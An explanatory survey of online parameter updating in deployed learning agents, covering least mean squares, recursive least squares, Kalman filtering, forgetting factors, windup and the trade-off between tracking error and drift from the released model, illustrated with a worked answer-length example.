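# Online parameter and belief updating in deployed learning agents, and bounds on drift

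## What a deployed learner updates, and what it means for drift to be bounded

Engineers train most machine-learning systems on a fixed dataset, test them and deploy them. After that, a system's behaviour changes only when they release a new version. An online learner keeps changing while people use it. Each measurement, rating or correction it receives changes its stored state, which affects what it does next.

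Control engineers have long used such updates to follow machines whose properties change as they run, but the practice is recent for language models. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, object that the usual approach throws away all the experience a model gathers after release. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a live system in which the company Cursor retrains a coding assistant on its users' reactions and can ship a new version every five hours.

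The reason for a deployed system to keep learning is that its environment changes. *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (Khodadadian, 2026) gives the examples of changing traffic conditions for a navigation system and shifting tastes for a recommendation system. But as the system learns, tests run before its release may no longer describe it, which is why bounds on drift are of interest. "Drift" has several senses, and a system can satisfy a tight bound in one sense while breaking any reasonable bound in another.

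### The common form of the update

Nearly every method in this field is a version of one rule:

new estimate = old estimate + gain × error

The agent updates its estimate by the rule θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + g (yₜ − θₜ), where θₜ is the estimate at step t and yₜ is the feedback signal the agent learns from at that step. The gain g is the fraction of the error, yₜ − θₜ, that the agent corrects.

An assistant might estimate from user feedback how long its answers should be. The estimate is measured in hundreds of words and starts at 1 on release, so the first answers are about 100 words long. After each answer, the user indicates a preferred length. If the gain is 0.2 and users begin to want 300 words, the first piece of feedback moves the estimate to 1 + 0.2 × (3 − 1) = 1.4, the next to 1.72, and the one after to 1.976. Each update removes a fifth of the remaining error, so after ten updates the estimate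 is about 21 words short of 300.

The assistant never changes if the gain g is 0, and it copies the latest user if g is 1. If the gain is 1/n, where n is the number of pieces of feedback so far, the estimate is the average of all the feedback, and each new piece changes it less. A constant gain between 0 and 1 gives recent feedback more weight than old feedback, which is a simple form of forgetting.

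More elaborate methods also correct an estimate by applying a gain to an error, but they define these terms differently. In recursive least squares, a standard algorithm for fitting a linear model one observation at a time, the estimate is a list of parameters and the error is the gap between a measurement and the model's prediction of it. The gain is a matrix, so it can correct some parameters strongly and others hardly at all. Lai and Bernstein (2023), in *Generalized Forgetting Recursive Least Squares*, show that ten published variants of the algorithm differ only in how they discount old data. Gradient descent, which is widely used to train neural networks, moves the parameters a small step down the slope of a loss function. For the loss ½(y − θ)², that step is the rule above, with the step size as the gain.

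### What the agent can change

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes a language agent by its model parameters and a persistent state outside the model, and counts an update to either or both as continual learning.

The most thorough option is to adjust all the weights. Another option, which uses fewer resources, is to leave them frozen and train an adapter, a small set of added weights. The common technique, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin matrices to each large weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million numbers, a rank-32 adapter has 262,144. In the setting of *SPACE-LoRA* (2026), where the agent gains one adapter per task, the weights in use at any time equal the original weights plus the scaled sum of the adapters. The adapters are therefore a record of how far the weights have moved, which is convenient for measuring drift, and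 removing them restores the released model.

Some agents hold a probability distribution instead of a single value. *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (2025), a survey, treats the distribution over a model's parameters as the current state of knowledge given the data so far. The answer-length assistant might hold "about 1, give or take 0.3". The width of the distribution sets the gain, so an agent that is unsure of its estimate should correct it more on the same evidence than one that is nearly certain.

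Finally, an agent can leave all its weights unchanged and write to a memory that it consults later. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) treats this as optimisation too, but of the text given to a frozen model. This fits the general rule less closely, because a note such as "this user found the last answer too short" records an error, but text has no obvious gain or unit of distance. The effects can still be large. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with frozen weights stored verdicts on its work and later corrections. With Mistral Large, it succeeded on single attempts 2.6 times as often as a baseline that looked things up in a fixed store.

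It is not yet clear which place works best. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, compared them on 109 tasks from four environments, using one nine-billion-parameter model. Without adaptation, the agent solved 28.8% of the tasks on average. Replaying earlier attempts in its context raised this to 49.4%, and adding reinforcement learning on an adapter raised it to 51.6%. Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, found the opposite order on an adversarial task, where weight updates carried over better to later scenarios than examples in context did, and the agent forgot less. The first comparison is broader, but its tasks came in random order from environments that did not change, so it doesn't show how well the same agent would adapt to environments that change. An agent can also combine the places. Dong and colleagues first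 have the model write down lessons from its transcripts, then train it to answer without the notes as it would have answered with them.

Batch retraining can use the same calculations as online updating, but it applies them less often. Developers collect data for weeks or months, train a candidate, and compare it with the current version before releasing or discarding it. The deployed version doesn't change between releases. An agent that learns continually trains while it is in use. Mirtaheri and colleagues score each task before the agent learns from it, because every task both counts towards the agent's performance and supplies experience for the next. The difference between batch and continual learning is a matter of degree. A five-hour retraining cycle falls somewhere in between, while a memory note can take effect on the next request.

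### What moves, and how far

In the answer-length example, the target θ* is the right length for the users at that moment. It can move because users change or because different users arrive. The feedback signal can change even when the target doesn't, for instance when a new rating button attracts mostly people who like long answers. The estimate moves whenever feedback arrives, even if the target stays fixed, because individual ratings vary.

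The way the target moves matters as well as the distance. According to *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025), most existing methods assume either abrupt changes or gradual drift. Khodadadian measures movement by summing the squares of the target's steps, so an abrupt change counts for more than a gradual one of the same size. A change in preferred length from 1 to 3 contributes 4 if it happens in one jump and 0.02 if it is spread evenly over 200 steps.

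Drift has to be measured against a reference point. Tracking error is the distance between the estimate and the target, and displacement is the distance between the current estimate and the estimate at release. The table gives both for the assistant once it has settled, with a gain of 0.2 wherever learning is on.

| Situation | Target | Feedback | Estimate | Tracking error | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
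| Users come to want 300 words | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| The same change, with learning switched off | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Users still want 100 words, but feedback is biased upwards | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Nothing changes, but ratings scatter by 1 around the target | 1 | 1 on average | around 1 | typically 0.33 | typically 0.33 |

A large displacement can be just what the users need, and a small one can be pure error.

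Behaviour drift is the change in what the agent does on the same inputs, measured against the released version. It need not increase with displacement. Suppose the assistant rounds its estimate to the nearest hundred words before writing. Moving the estimate from 1.45 to 1.55 hundred words then doubles the length of every answer, while moving it from 1.55 to 2.45 changes nothing. If the agent learns through an external memory, the displacement of the weights stays at exactly zero however much its behaviour changes.

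A success rate also doesn't capture behaviour drift. Mirtaheri and colleagues found that agents with earlier attempts in their context solved more tasks and made fewer lookups, but often skipped inspecting and checking the task at hand.

### Why tracking error and displacement cannot both stay bounded

Write θ₀ for the released value. The distance from there to the target is never more than the sum of the other two distances:

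|θ*ₜ − θ₀| ≤ |θ*ₜ − θₜ| + |θₜ − θ₀|

If the target has moved a distance D from the released value, then by the triangle inequality at least one of the tracking error and the displacement is D/2 or more. This holds for a billion weights as well as for a single number. So if the target can move arbitrarily far, no update rule can keep both within a fixed bound.

Suppose the preferred length rises by one word per answer, or 0.01 in the assistant's units. With a gain of 0.2 and no noise, the estimate falls behind until each correction matches the target's step, which happens at a lag of 0.01/0.2 = 0.05, or five words. After 1,000 answers the target is 11 and the estimate is 10.95, so the tracking error is only 0.05 but the displacement is 9.95. If the developers cap the estimate at 2, displacement cannot exceed 1 in this example, but after the same 1,000 answers the tracking error is 9 and still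 rising.

Theorems about tracking can limit how far an estimate falls from its target even when both move far from where they started. Lai and Bernstein prove that the tracking error of recursive least squares with forgetting eventually stays within a fixed limit, provided that the target's steps and the noise are bounded and that the data and the gain meet certain conditions. The target's greatest size enters this limit only as a multiplier of the noise in the model's inputs. If the inputs are exact, that term vanishes, and the limit is the same for a target 10 units from its start as for one 10,000 units away. *Error Bounds and Applications for Stochastic Approximation with Non-Decaying Gain* (2020) includes a simulation of a target that travels far in the plane. Apart from random disturbances, the target moved one unit north and one unit east at each of 500 steps, then north and west for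 another 500, ending about 1,000 units from where it began. The estimates stayed close to it throughout. The calculated bounds on the tracking error were conservative but fairly close to the error measured over 25 runs.

Which distance to bound depends on how much one trusts the feedback. If the feedback again climbs from 1 to 11, but this time the users' real preference stays at 1, the cap at 2 limits the tracking error to 1, while the uncapped assistant's error is 9.95. The feedback is identical in both cases, so no update rule that uses only the feedback can distinguish them. The choice has to rest on outside knowledge, such as an independent check of what users want.

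Even with honest feedback, the tracking error can't be reduced below a certain level, because a smaller gain averages out more noise but lags further behind a moving target. If the target rises by 0.01 per answer and independent ratings vary around it with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 0.2 gives a lag of 0.05 and typical fluctuations of 0.33, while a gain of 0.01 gives a lag of 1 and fluctuations of 0.07. Khodadadian's formula gives a gain of about 0.058 here, with lag and fluctuations both near 0.17. He also proves, for independent Gaussian noise and a range of target speeds that includes this case, that no estimator can improve on the worst-case total squared error of a gain chosen this way by more than a constant factor, even if it sees all future feedback. His proof allows a factor of 8,192, so the result establishes how the error grows with noise and target movement but is little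 help in predicting its size in a given system.

### Four kinds of guarantee

An ultimate bound is a limit that the tracking error eventually stays within, whatever its starting value. A regret bound limits how far the agent's total loss can exceed that of a comparison, which may be the best single value in hindsight or a sequence of values that changes over time. A long-run average guarantee requires errors to cancel, so that the assistant's answers are too long about as much as they are too short, though any one answer may be far off. A limit on distance from the released system keeps displacement or behaviour drift within a chosen range, whatever the feedback.

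These guarantees differ even in the simplest setting. In *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning*, Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani (2025) ran the basic update with a gain of 0.2 on independent random data around a fixed mean. The average error went to zero, but the regret per step did not, because the estimate kept fluctuating around the mean and each fluctuation added to the loss. They also construct sequences with zero regret whose average error never shrinks, so neither guarantee implies the other.

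The long-run average does have an exact link to displacement. Every step moves the estimate by the gain times the error, so the steps add up, and after T steps

average error = (θ_T − θ₀) / (g T)

where θ_T is the estimate after those T steps. As Angelopoulos and colleagues point out, the average error therefore vanishes exactly when displacement grows more slowly than time. For the assistant whose target rises by a word per answer, the formula gives 9.95/(0.2 × 1,000), or just under 0.05. That is the five-word lag again, and it persists for as long as the target keeps climbing. A cap on the estimate breaks the link, because the estimate then stops moving by the full gain times the error. The assistant held at 2 has a displacement of only 1, and its average error goes on growing with the feedback.

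## Recursive estimation: correcting an estimate one observation at a time

The answer-length assistant keeps one number and corrects it with a gain that its developers chose. Most agents estimate many parameters, and a gain that suits one parameter may be far too large or too small for another. Three standard algorithms set the gain in different ways. In least mean squares (LMS), the developer fixes a step size. Recursive least squares (RLS) calculates the gain from the data so far. The Kalman filter also takes into account how fast the target is likely to move.

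All three use the same model. At step t the agent receives a list of n inputs, xₜ, and a feedback signal, yₜ, related by

yₜ = xₜᵀθ*ₜ + vₜ

where θ*ₜ is now a list of n target values and vₜ is noise. The product xₜᵀθ*ₜ multiplies each input by its parameter and adds up the results.

Suppose users of the assistant want longer answers to technical questions. The first input is always 1, and the second is 1 for a technical question and 0 otherwise. The first parameter is the base length, and the second is the extra length for technical questions. At release the estimate is (1, 0), in hundreds of words.

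### Least mean squares

Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff devised LMS at Stanford University in 1960. Its update is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + μ xₜ (yₜ − xₜᵀθₜ)

where μ is the step size. This is gradient descent on the squared error of the latest observation. When the statistics of the inputs don't change, the average squared error forms a bowl over the possible parameter values, as *Stationary and Nonstationary Learning Characteristics of the LMS Adaptive Filter* describes, and each update is a noisy step towards the bottom.

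Suppose μ = 0.2 and a user asks a technical question and wants a 300-word answer. The prediction is 1, so the error is 2. Both inputs are 1, so both parameters rise by 0.4, to (1.4, 0.4). The next user asks an ordinary question and wants a 100-word answer. The error is −0.4, and only the base length changes, to 1.32.

LMS stores only the n parameters and needs about 2n multiplications per step. But if the step size μ is too large, the corrections overshoot and the error grows. Solo (2019) averages the updates over many steps and finds that the averaged system is stable if 0 < μ < 2/λmax, where λmax is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of average input products. For inputs with zero mean, λmax is their variance in the direction where they vary most. Even when μ is in this range, the estimate keeps fluctuating around the target instead of converging to a point.

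The average error can shrink while the mean squared error grows. For a single input x drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance s, each update multiplies the error by 1 − μx², apart from noise. The average of this factor is 1 − μs, so the average error shrinks whenever μs is below 2. The average of the factor's square is 1 − 2μs + 3μ²s², which is below 1 only if μs is below 2/3. At μs = 1, the average error vanishes after one step but the mean squared error doubles at every step, because occasional large inputs cause huge corrections in both directions. With several independent Gaussian inputs, a safe choice is to keep μ times the sum of their variances below 2/3.

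Normalised LMS avoids the problem by dividing each step by the size of the inputs. *Adaptive Filtering With Reduced Computational Complexity Using SOPOT Arithmetic* (2026) gives its update as

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + μ xₜ (yₜ − xₜᵀθₜ) / (c + xₜᵀxₜ)

with μ between 0 and 1 and a small constant c that prevents division by zero. Hovd and Bitmead, in *Directional Leakage and Parameter Drift*, derive the case μ = 1 from a compromise. The new estimate minimises the squared error on the latest observation plus c times the squared distance from the old estimate. A large c therefore makes the agent more reluctant to move.

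Neither version can give every parameter a suitable gain. If two unrelated inputs have variances of 1 and 0.01, a step size of 0.1 removes about a tenth of the first parameter's error per step but only a thousandth of the second's. A step size large enough to correct the second quickly would destabilise the first. *Tracking Performance of Online Stochastic Learners* (2020) analyses LMS on a randomly moving target. Its result for small step sizes depends on the smallest eigenvalue of the input matrix, which corresponds to the direction where learning is slowest.

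### Recursive least squares

RLS finds the estimate that best fits all the data so far. It minimises the sum of squared errors plus a penalty for moving away from the released estimate:

Σ (yᵢ − xᵢᵀθ)² + (θ − θ₀)ᵀP₀⁻¹(θ − θ₀)

P₀ is an n by n matrix that the developer chooses. A small P₀ makes the penalty strong. With a single parameter and an input of 1, a P₀ of 0.01 has the same effect as 100 past observations at the released value. The penalty's weight stays fixed as data accumulate, so its influence fades.

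The agent doesn't need to keep the old data to find this minimum. At each step it calculates a list of gains, corrects the estimate and then reduces P:

kₜ = Pₜxₜ / (1 + xₜᵀPₜxₜ)

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + kₜ (yₜ − xₜᵀθₜ)

Pₜ₊₁ = Pₜ − kₜxₜᵀPₜ

On the same two observations as before, with P₀ equal to the identity matrix, the first gain is 1/3 for each parameter, and the estimate moves to (1.67, 0.67). The second observation lowers the base length to 1.4 and raises the extra length to 0.8, even though the question wasn't technical. LMS did not change the extra length at this step. The first observation had shown only that the two parameters should add up to more than 1, so once the second showed that the base length was too high, more of that sum had to come from the extra length.

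P contains the information that makes this possible. After the first observation, its diagonal entries are 2/3 and its off-diagonal entries are −1/3. The diagonal entries are the variances of the two parameter errors, and the negative entries mean that if one parameter is too high, the other is probably too low. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) shows that P follows the covariance of the parameter error when the noise is independent from step to step with a variance of 1, so this interpretation is exact under those conditions.

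For one parameter it is easy to see why this uncertainty should set the gain. The old estimate has an error of variance P, and the new observation has noise of variance r. A correction with gain g leaves an error of variance (1 − g)²P + g²r, which is smallest at

g = P / (P + r)

If the assistant's belief about answer length, in hundreds of words, is "1, give or take 0.3", P is 0.09. With r = 1, the gain is 0.083, and a user who wants 300 words moves the estimate to 1.17. If the belief is "1, give or take 1", the gain is 0.5 and the same user moves the estimate to 2.

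The storage for P and the work per step both grow with n². This is still less work than solving the whole least-squares problem again after each observation. According to *Regularization-Induced Bias and Consistency in Recursive Least Squares* (2021), the batch method has to invert an n by n matrix, whereas the recursive method inverts one only as large as the number of measurements per step. With one measurement, the inversion is an ordinary division. For the rank-32 adapter of 262,144 numbers in the previous section, however, P would have about 69 billion entries, too many to use in full.

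RLS has no step size, so it has no step-size limit to satisfy. Goel, Bruce and Bernstein (2020), in *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting*, show that its prediction error goes to zero on noise-free data from a fixed target, even if the inputs vary too little to identify every parameter. In practice, rounding errors can still cause problems, and *Adaptive Filtering With Reduced Computational Complexity Using SOPOT Arithmetic* warns of instability when the arithmetic has limited precision.

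### Why recursive least squares stops learning

The update of P has an equivalent form that makes its long-run behaviour clear:

Pₜ₊₁⁻¹ = Pₜ⁻¹ + xₜxₜᵀ

Each observation adds information, and no step removes any. The formula for P doesn't include the feedback yₜ, so an observation that contradicts all earlier ones reduces P as much as one that fits them perfectly.

Goel and colleagues prove that P tends to zero, and P⁻¹ grows in proportion to the number of observations, under persistent excitation, the condition that every stretch of data of some fixed length is informative about every parameter. If the data are informative about only some directions in parameter space, the gain tends to zero only in those directions. In one of their examples, two varying inputs become constant after 2,500 steps, and P⁻¹ then grows in only one direction.

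This is ideal for a fixed target, because the estimate should settle as evidence accumulates. It is a serious fault when the target can move. Suppose the assistant estimates a single length, with P₀ = 1, and its first 1,000 users all want 100 words. The gain has fallen to about 0.001. Then every user begins to want 300 words. After k more answers the estimate is

1 + 2k / (1,001 + k)

which gives 118 words after 100 answers. The assistant needs about 9,000 answers to close nine-tenths of the gap, while a constant gain of 0.2 does so in 11. If the target rises steadily, the estimate is roughly the average of all its past values, so the lag grows for as long as the rise continues. At one word per answer, it reaches about 500 words after 1,000 answers.

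Hovd and Bitmead write that least squares without forgetting "will essentially turn itself off". Lai and Bernstein therefore use "forgetting" as the general term for anything that lets P grow as well as shrink. A forgetting factor does this by discounting old data, and the Kalman filter does it by adding uncertainty at each step.

### The Kalman filter

Kalman (1960) published the filter in *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems*. He derived an equation for how the covariance of the best possible estimate's error changes over time, and the filter's gains follow directly from its solution. For parameters that take random steps, the model adds one equation to those above:

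θ*ₜ = θ*ₜ₋₁ + wₜ

The steps wₜ have mean zero and covariance Q, and the measurement noise has variance r. The agent first widens its uncertainty to allow for the latest step, then makes a correction like that of RLS:

Sₜ = Pₜ + Q

kₜ = Sₜxₜ / (xₜᵀSₜxₜ + r)

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + kₜ (yₜ − xₜᵀθₜ)

Pₜ₊₁ = Sₜ − kₜxₜᵀSₜ

Setting Q = 0 and r = 1 gives RLS exactly. Conversely, *Adaptive Kalman Filtering Developed from Recursive Least Squares Forgetting Algorithms* (2024) derives the Kalman filter as the minimiser of a least-squares objective with a forgetting term. For this model, the filter needs about as much storage and computation as RLS. If Q and r are correct and the noise and steps are independent of one another, no linear method has a smaller mean squared error. If the noise and steps are also Gaussian, no nonlinear method does either, though a different filter may be better for other distributions.

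The effect of Q is clearest with one parameter and an input of 1, a case that *The Kalman Filter*, an online textbook chapter, calls the local level model. Here q is the variance of the target's steps, and this example uses q = 0.01, r = 1 and P₀ = 1. The gain starts at 0.50, falls to 0.12 by the tenth observation, and levels off at 0.095, where each observation removes as much uncertainty as the target's next step adds. The gain of RLS is similar at the tenth observation, 0.091, but it keeps falling. Once the Kalman filter's gain has levelled off, the filter closes nine-tenths of the gap in about 23 answers after the jump from 100 to 300 words, however long the quiet period before the jump.

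The Kalman filter has no step size to choose either. With one parameter, its gain always lies between 0 and 1, well within the range of 0 to 2 where a constant gain is stable. With several parameters, the filter still depends on the data, because P grows by the corresponding part of Q at every step in any direction that no observation informs. *Adaptive Control* notes that the filter's observability condition corresponds to persistent excitation.

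### The trade-off between lag and noise

Once the gain has settled, the Kalman filter for one parameter is the basic update with a constant g. Its error can therefore be compared with that of any other constant gain. Let eₜ be the error left after the correction at step t. Before that correction the error is eₜ₋₁ + wₜ, because the target has just moved. The correction removes a fraction g of this and lets in the same fraction of the noise:

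eₜ = (1 − g)(eₜ₋₁ + wₜ) − g vₜ

*Interpretable Gradient Descent for Kalman Gain* (2025) gives the general version of this equation, for any fixed gain matrix. Squaring both sides and averaging removes the cross terms, because the steps and the noise are independent. If V is the mean squared error once it has settled, then V = (1 − g)²(V + q) + g²r, and therefore

V = ((1 − g)²q + g²r) / (g(2 − g))

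The first part of the numerator comes from the target's movement and the second from noise. The table shows how both parts change with the gain, again for q = 0.01 and r = 1.

| Gain | Error from movement | Error from noise | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.005 | 0.50 |
| 0.095 (Kalman) | 0.045 | 0.050 | 0.095 |
| 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

For small gains, V is roughly q/(2g) + gr/2. This is smallest when the two terms are equal, at a gain of √(q/r), or 0.1 here. Halving or doubling the Kalman gain raises the error by only about 30%. With plain RLS, the mean squared error on this target keeps growing by about q/3 per observation and passes 3 within 1,000 observations.

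A target that moves steadily behaves differently. If it moves by δ per step and there is no noise, the error settles where eₜ = (1 − g)(eₜ₋₁ + δ) repeats the same value, which gives a lag of

δ(1 − g) / g

just after each correction. The five-word lag in the previous section is the one just before a correction, δ/g, and it shrinks to four words just after.

A target that moves steadily in one direction is harder to follow than one that moves randomly at the same speed, because random steps partly cancel. A steady movement of 0.1 per step has the same mean squared step as the random target in the table. Yet at the Kalman gain of 0.095 the lag is 0.95, and with noise of variance 1 the mean squared error is also about 0.95, ten times the filter's P. The formula from Khodadadian accounts for steady movement and gives a gain of 0.27, which lowers the error to 0.23. Using 0.27 on the random target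 would raise its error from 0.095 to 0.17. For a developer who doesn't know which kind of movement to expect, the larger gain seems safer, because it adds much less error on the random target than it removes on the steady one.

The Kalman filter can also remove the steady lag if its model estimates the target's speed as well. *An Introduction to the Kalman Filter* (Welch and Bishop, 2004) gives the general form, in which a matrix carries the state from one step to the next, so the predicted length can rise by the estimated speed before each observation arrives. The filter must then estimate two quantities from the same noisy feedback.

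### When the assumed variances are wrong

Developers rarely know q and r. For one parameter, the settled gain satisfies

g² / (1 − g) = q / r

so only the ratio of the two affects the estimate. The filter's stated variance P, however, settles at g times the assumed r. In the next table the true values are still q = 0.01 and r = 1, and one assumption at a time is wrong by a factor of 100.

| Assumption | Gain | Actual mean squared error | Stated variance P |
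|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| q too small | 0.010 | 0.50 | 0.010 |
| r too large | 0.010 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| q too large | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| r too small | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.006 |

Underestimating q and overestimating r produce the same sluggish estimate, but P is too small by a factor of 50 in the first case and too large by a factor of 2 in the second. Underestimating r is worse still, because the estimate follows the noise while P is so small that the estimate looks almost exact. P is computed entirely from the assumptions and the inputs, so it isn't evidence that the estimate is good.

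*Adaptive Sequential Stochastic Optimization* (2016) found a similar effect in simulation. The average error criterion was 0.018 for a Kalman filter with the correct parameters and 0.094 ± 0.053 for one with incorrect parameters, so the size of the difference is uncertain, though its direction is fairly clear.

A better check uses the prediction errors, yₜ − xₜᵀθₜ, which engineers call innovations. In the one-parameter case, their variance should be P + q + r. A filter with q set 100 times too small predicts a variance of 1.01, but the actual value is 1.51, and a few hundred observations would reveal the difference. The actual innovation variance is V + q + r, and only V depends on the gain, so a developer can find the gain that minimizes V by minimizing the innovation variance, without knowing q or r.

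This check relies on noise that is independent from one observation to the next. The noise in people's feedback often isn't, for instance when many similar users arrive together. Suppose each noise value has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before. Khodadadian's formula for correlated noise then implies that at a gain of 0.095 the error from noise is almost ten times as large, and the total mean squared error rises from 0.095 to 0.53. A lower innovation variance also no longer indicates a better gain. Raising the gain from 0.095 to 1 reduces the variance from 0.62 to 0.21, because the last user's noise helps to predict the next user's, but it increases the total mean squared error from 0.53 to 1.

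Khodadadian avoids estimating q and r by running several trackers side by side, with gains of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. After each prediction the agent receives a separate, unbiased reading of the target, and trackers that were closer to these readings get more weight in the combined estimate. For the assistant, the readings might come from asking randomly chosen users what length they wanted. The total expected squared error is at most that of the best tracker plus 8B² ln(m), where m is the number of trackers and B is the radius of a region known to contain the target. If B is 10, this penalty could be as much as 1.9 per step over 1,000 steps, which is too large to be useful, but it falls to 0.0024 per step over a million steps. Khodadadian notes that Baby and Wang had already adapted to unknown movement of a single number without separate readings, though their method requires the noise level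 and the length of the run in advance.

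## Forgetting old data

Plain RLS gives every observation the same weight for ever, so each new one counts for less. Exponential forgetting lets the weight of an observation shrink with its age. After step t, the estimate minimises

Σ λᵗ⁻ⁱ (yᵢ − xᵢᵀθ)² + λᵗ⁺¹ (θ − θ₀)ᵀP₀⁻¹(θ − θ₀)

where the forgetting factor λ is between 0 and 1 and the sum runs over all observations up to t. The latest observation has weight 1, the one before it λ, and the one before that λ². The penalty for leaving the released estimate fades at the same rate. With λ = 0.99, it has only 0.004% of its weight left after 1,000 steps, so it does nothing to limit displacement in the long run.

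The agent can still minimise this cost without storing old data. At each step, the cost is λ times the previous cost plus the newest squared error. The previous cost is a bowl with its lowest point at θₜ and its steepness given by Pₜ⁻¹. Apart from a constant, the new cost is therefore

λ (θ − θₜ)ᵀPₜ⁻¹(θ − θₜ) + (yₜ − xₜᵀθ)²

Plain RLS would minimise the same expression with Pₜ/λ in place of Pₜ. The solution is

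Pₜ₊₁⁻¹ = λPₜ⁻¹ + xₜxₜᵀ

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + Pₜ₊₁xₜ (yₜ − xₜᵀθₜ)

Dividing the covariance P by the forgetting factor λ is the same as adding (1/λ − 1)P to it. *Adaptive Kalman Filtering Developed from Recursive Least Squares Forgetting Algorithms* points out that this makes exponential forgetting a Kalman filter whose process noise covariance Q is always (1/λ − 1)P. At λ = 0.99, the filter adds about 1% to every variance at each step.

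The weights 1, λ, λ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − λ), which engineers call the effective memory. For λ = 0.99 it is 100 observations, and the latest 100 observations carry 63% of the total weight. If the assistant estimates a single length, P and the gain both settle at 1 − λ. A constant gain of 0.2 therefore corresponds to λ = 0.8 and a memory of five answers. With λ = 0.99, the assistant closes nine-tenths of the gap between 100 and 300 words in 229 answers, however many answers came before the change. Plain RLS needed about 9,000 after 1,000 answers with no change.

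The choice of λ trades lag against noise, as with any constant gain. Goel and colleagues report that RLS performance is often extremely sensitive to λ, and that engineers usually find a value between 0.99 and 0.9999 by trial and error. This range corresponds to memories of 100 to 10,000 observations.

### Persistent excitation

A forgetting factor below 1 removes old information at a fixed rate, whether or not new information replaces it. Under persistent excitation, new information keeps arriving about every parameter. The exact condition is that there are a number of steps N and a constant α > 0 such that, for every starting step k,

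xₖxₖᵀ + xₖ₊₁xₖ₊₁ᵀ + … + xₖ₊ₙ₋₁xₖ₊ₙ₋₁ᵀ ⪰ αI (with n = N in the subscripts)

The sign ⪰ means that for every unit vector v in parameter space, the sum of (xᵢᵀv)² over those N steps is at least α.

In the two-parameter version of the assistant, the input is (1, 0) for an ordinary question and (1, 1) for a technical one. If the two kinds alternate, the condition holds with N = 2 and α = 0.38. If every fiftieth question is technical, it holds with N = 50 and α = 0.98. If technical questions stop, no N is large enough, because the sum stays at zero in the direction of the extra length.

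For a forgetting factor λ below 1, Goel and colleagues prove that P stays between fixed positive limits if and only if the inputs are bounded and persistently exciting. Their upper limit can be very loose. When every fiftieth question is technical and λ = 0.99, the limit on the variance of the extra length is 66, but the variance settles into a cycle that peaks at about 0.66.

### Windup

Suppose P is diagonal at release, both variances are 0.01, λ is 0.99, and the first 1,000 questions are all ordinary. The variance of the base length stays at 0.01, because each answer replaces the information that forgetting removes. No new information arrives about the extra length, so forgetting divides its variance by 0.99 a thousand times:

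0.01 / 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01 × 23,164 ≈ 232

The released value of the extra length started with the weight of 100 observations and now has the weight of 0.004.

Then a user asks a technical question and wants a 250-word answer. The estimate is still (1, 0), in hundreds of words, so the error is 150 words. The gain for the extra length is 232/(232 + 0.01 + 0.99), or about 0.996, so the extra length jumps from 0 to 149 words. If the same question had come first, the extra length would have risen by only 1.5 words. Ratings scatter by about 100 words, so most of the 149-word jump may be noise. The variance of the extra length then falls to about 1, the variance of a single rating, so the update after the next technical question still corrects about half of the error on that question.

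This unlimited growth of the gain in directions that receive no new data is called windup. Some growth is reasonable, since users' wishes about technical answers may have changed. But exponential forgetting adds uncertainty in proportion to the existing uncertainty, so the variance grows geometrically. A Kalman filter with a fixed q of 0.0001 adds about as much variance at the first step, but after 1,000 steps its variance is only 0.11. At that variance, the 250-word request would raise the extra length by about 15 words.

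Windup doesn't show up in prediction errors, because the errors on ordinary questions don't depend on the extra length. The condition number of P, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest, is more useful for detecting it. This number rises from 1 to about 23,000 in the example, and Goel and colleagues suggest it as a test for the loss of persistent excitation.

Windup can ruin an estimate even when the data contain no noise. In one of Goel and colleagues' simulations, RLS with λ = 0.999 fitted ten parameters to a system driven by three sine waves, which supplied information in only six directions. P grew in the other four until rounding errors corrupted the calculation and the estimate diverged.

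### One update for many schemes

Engineers have proposed many remedies for windup. Lai and Bernstein write them all as one update:

Pₜ₊₁⁻¹ = Pₜ⁻¹ − Fₜ + xₜxₜᵀ

The estimate follows the same rule as before. P⁻¹ is the agent's information about the parameters, and the forgetting matrix Fₜ is the part the agent discards at step t. Plain RLS has Fₜ = 0, and exponential forgetting has Fₜ = (1 − λ)Pₜ⁻¹. The difference Pₜ⁻¹ − Fₜ must stay positive definite, so the agent can't discard more information in any direction than it has.

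Lai and Bernstein also give a cost function that this update minimises. It includes the usual squared errors and the penalty for moving away from the released estimate, but subtracts the sum of (θ − θᵢ)ᵀFᵢ(θ − θᵢ) over the agent's earlier estimates θᵢ. The subtracted sum grows as θ moves away from those estimates, which offsets the influence of the old data behind them. Many of the schemes began as direct changes to the update of P, with no cost function. The common form provides one for them and allows a single set of stability theorems to cover all the schemes.

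Variable-rate forgetting is exponential forgetting with a λ that changes from step to step. *Adaptive Kalman Filtering Developed from Recursive Least Squares Forgetting Algorithms* simulates a weight on a spring that sometimes hits a wall the filter's model doesn't include. The method lowers λ, to no less than 0.5, when a short-run average of the squared prediction errors is unusually large compared with a longer-run average. After each of four collisions, λ dropped briefly, P rose, and the filter recovered faster than a standard Kalman filter.

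If errors remain small during a quiet period, λ stays near 1 and little windup occurs. But when λ falls, it falls for every parameter. Suppose the assistant's ordinary users suddenly want longer answers and λ drops to 0.5 for ten answers. The variance of the estimated extra length for technical questions then grows by a factor of 1,024, even if none of those ten answers was to a technical question.

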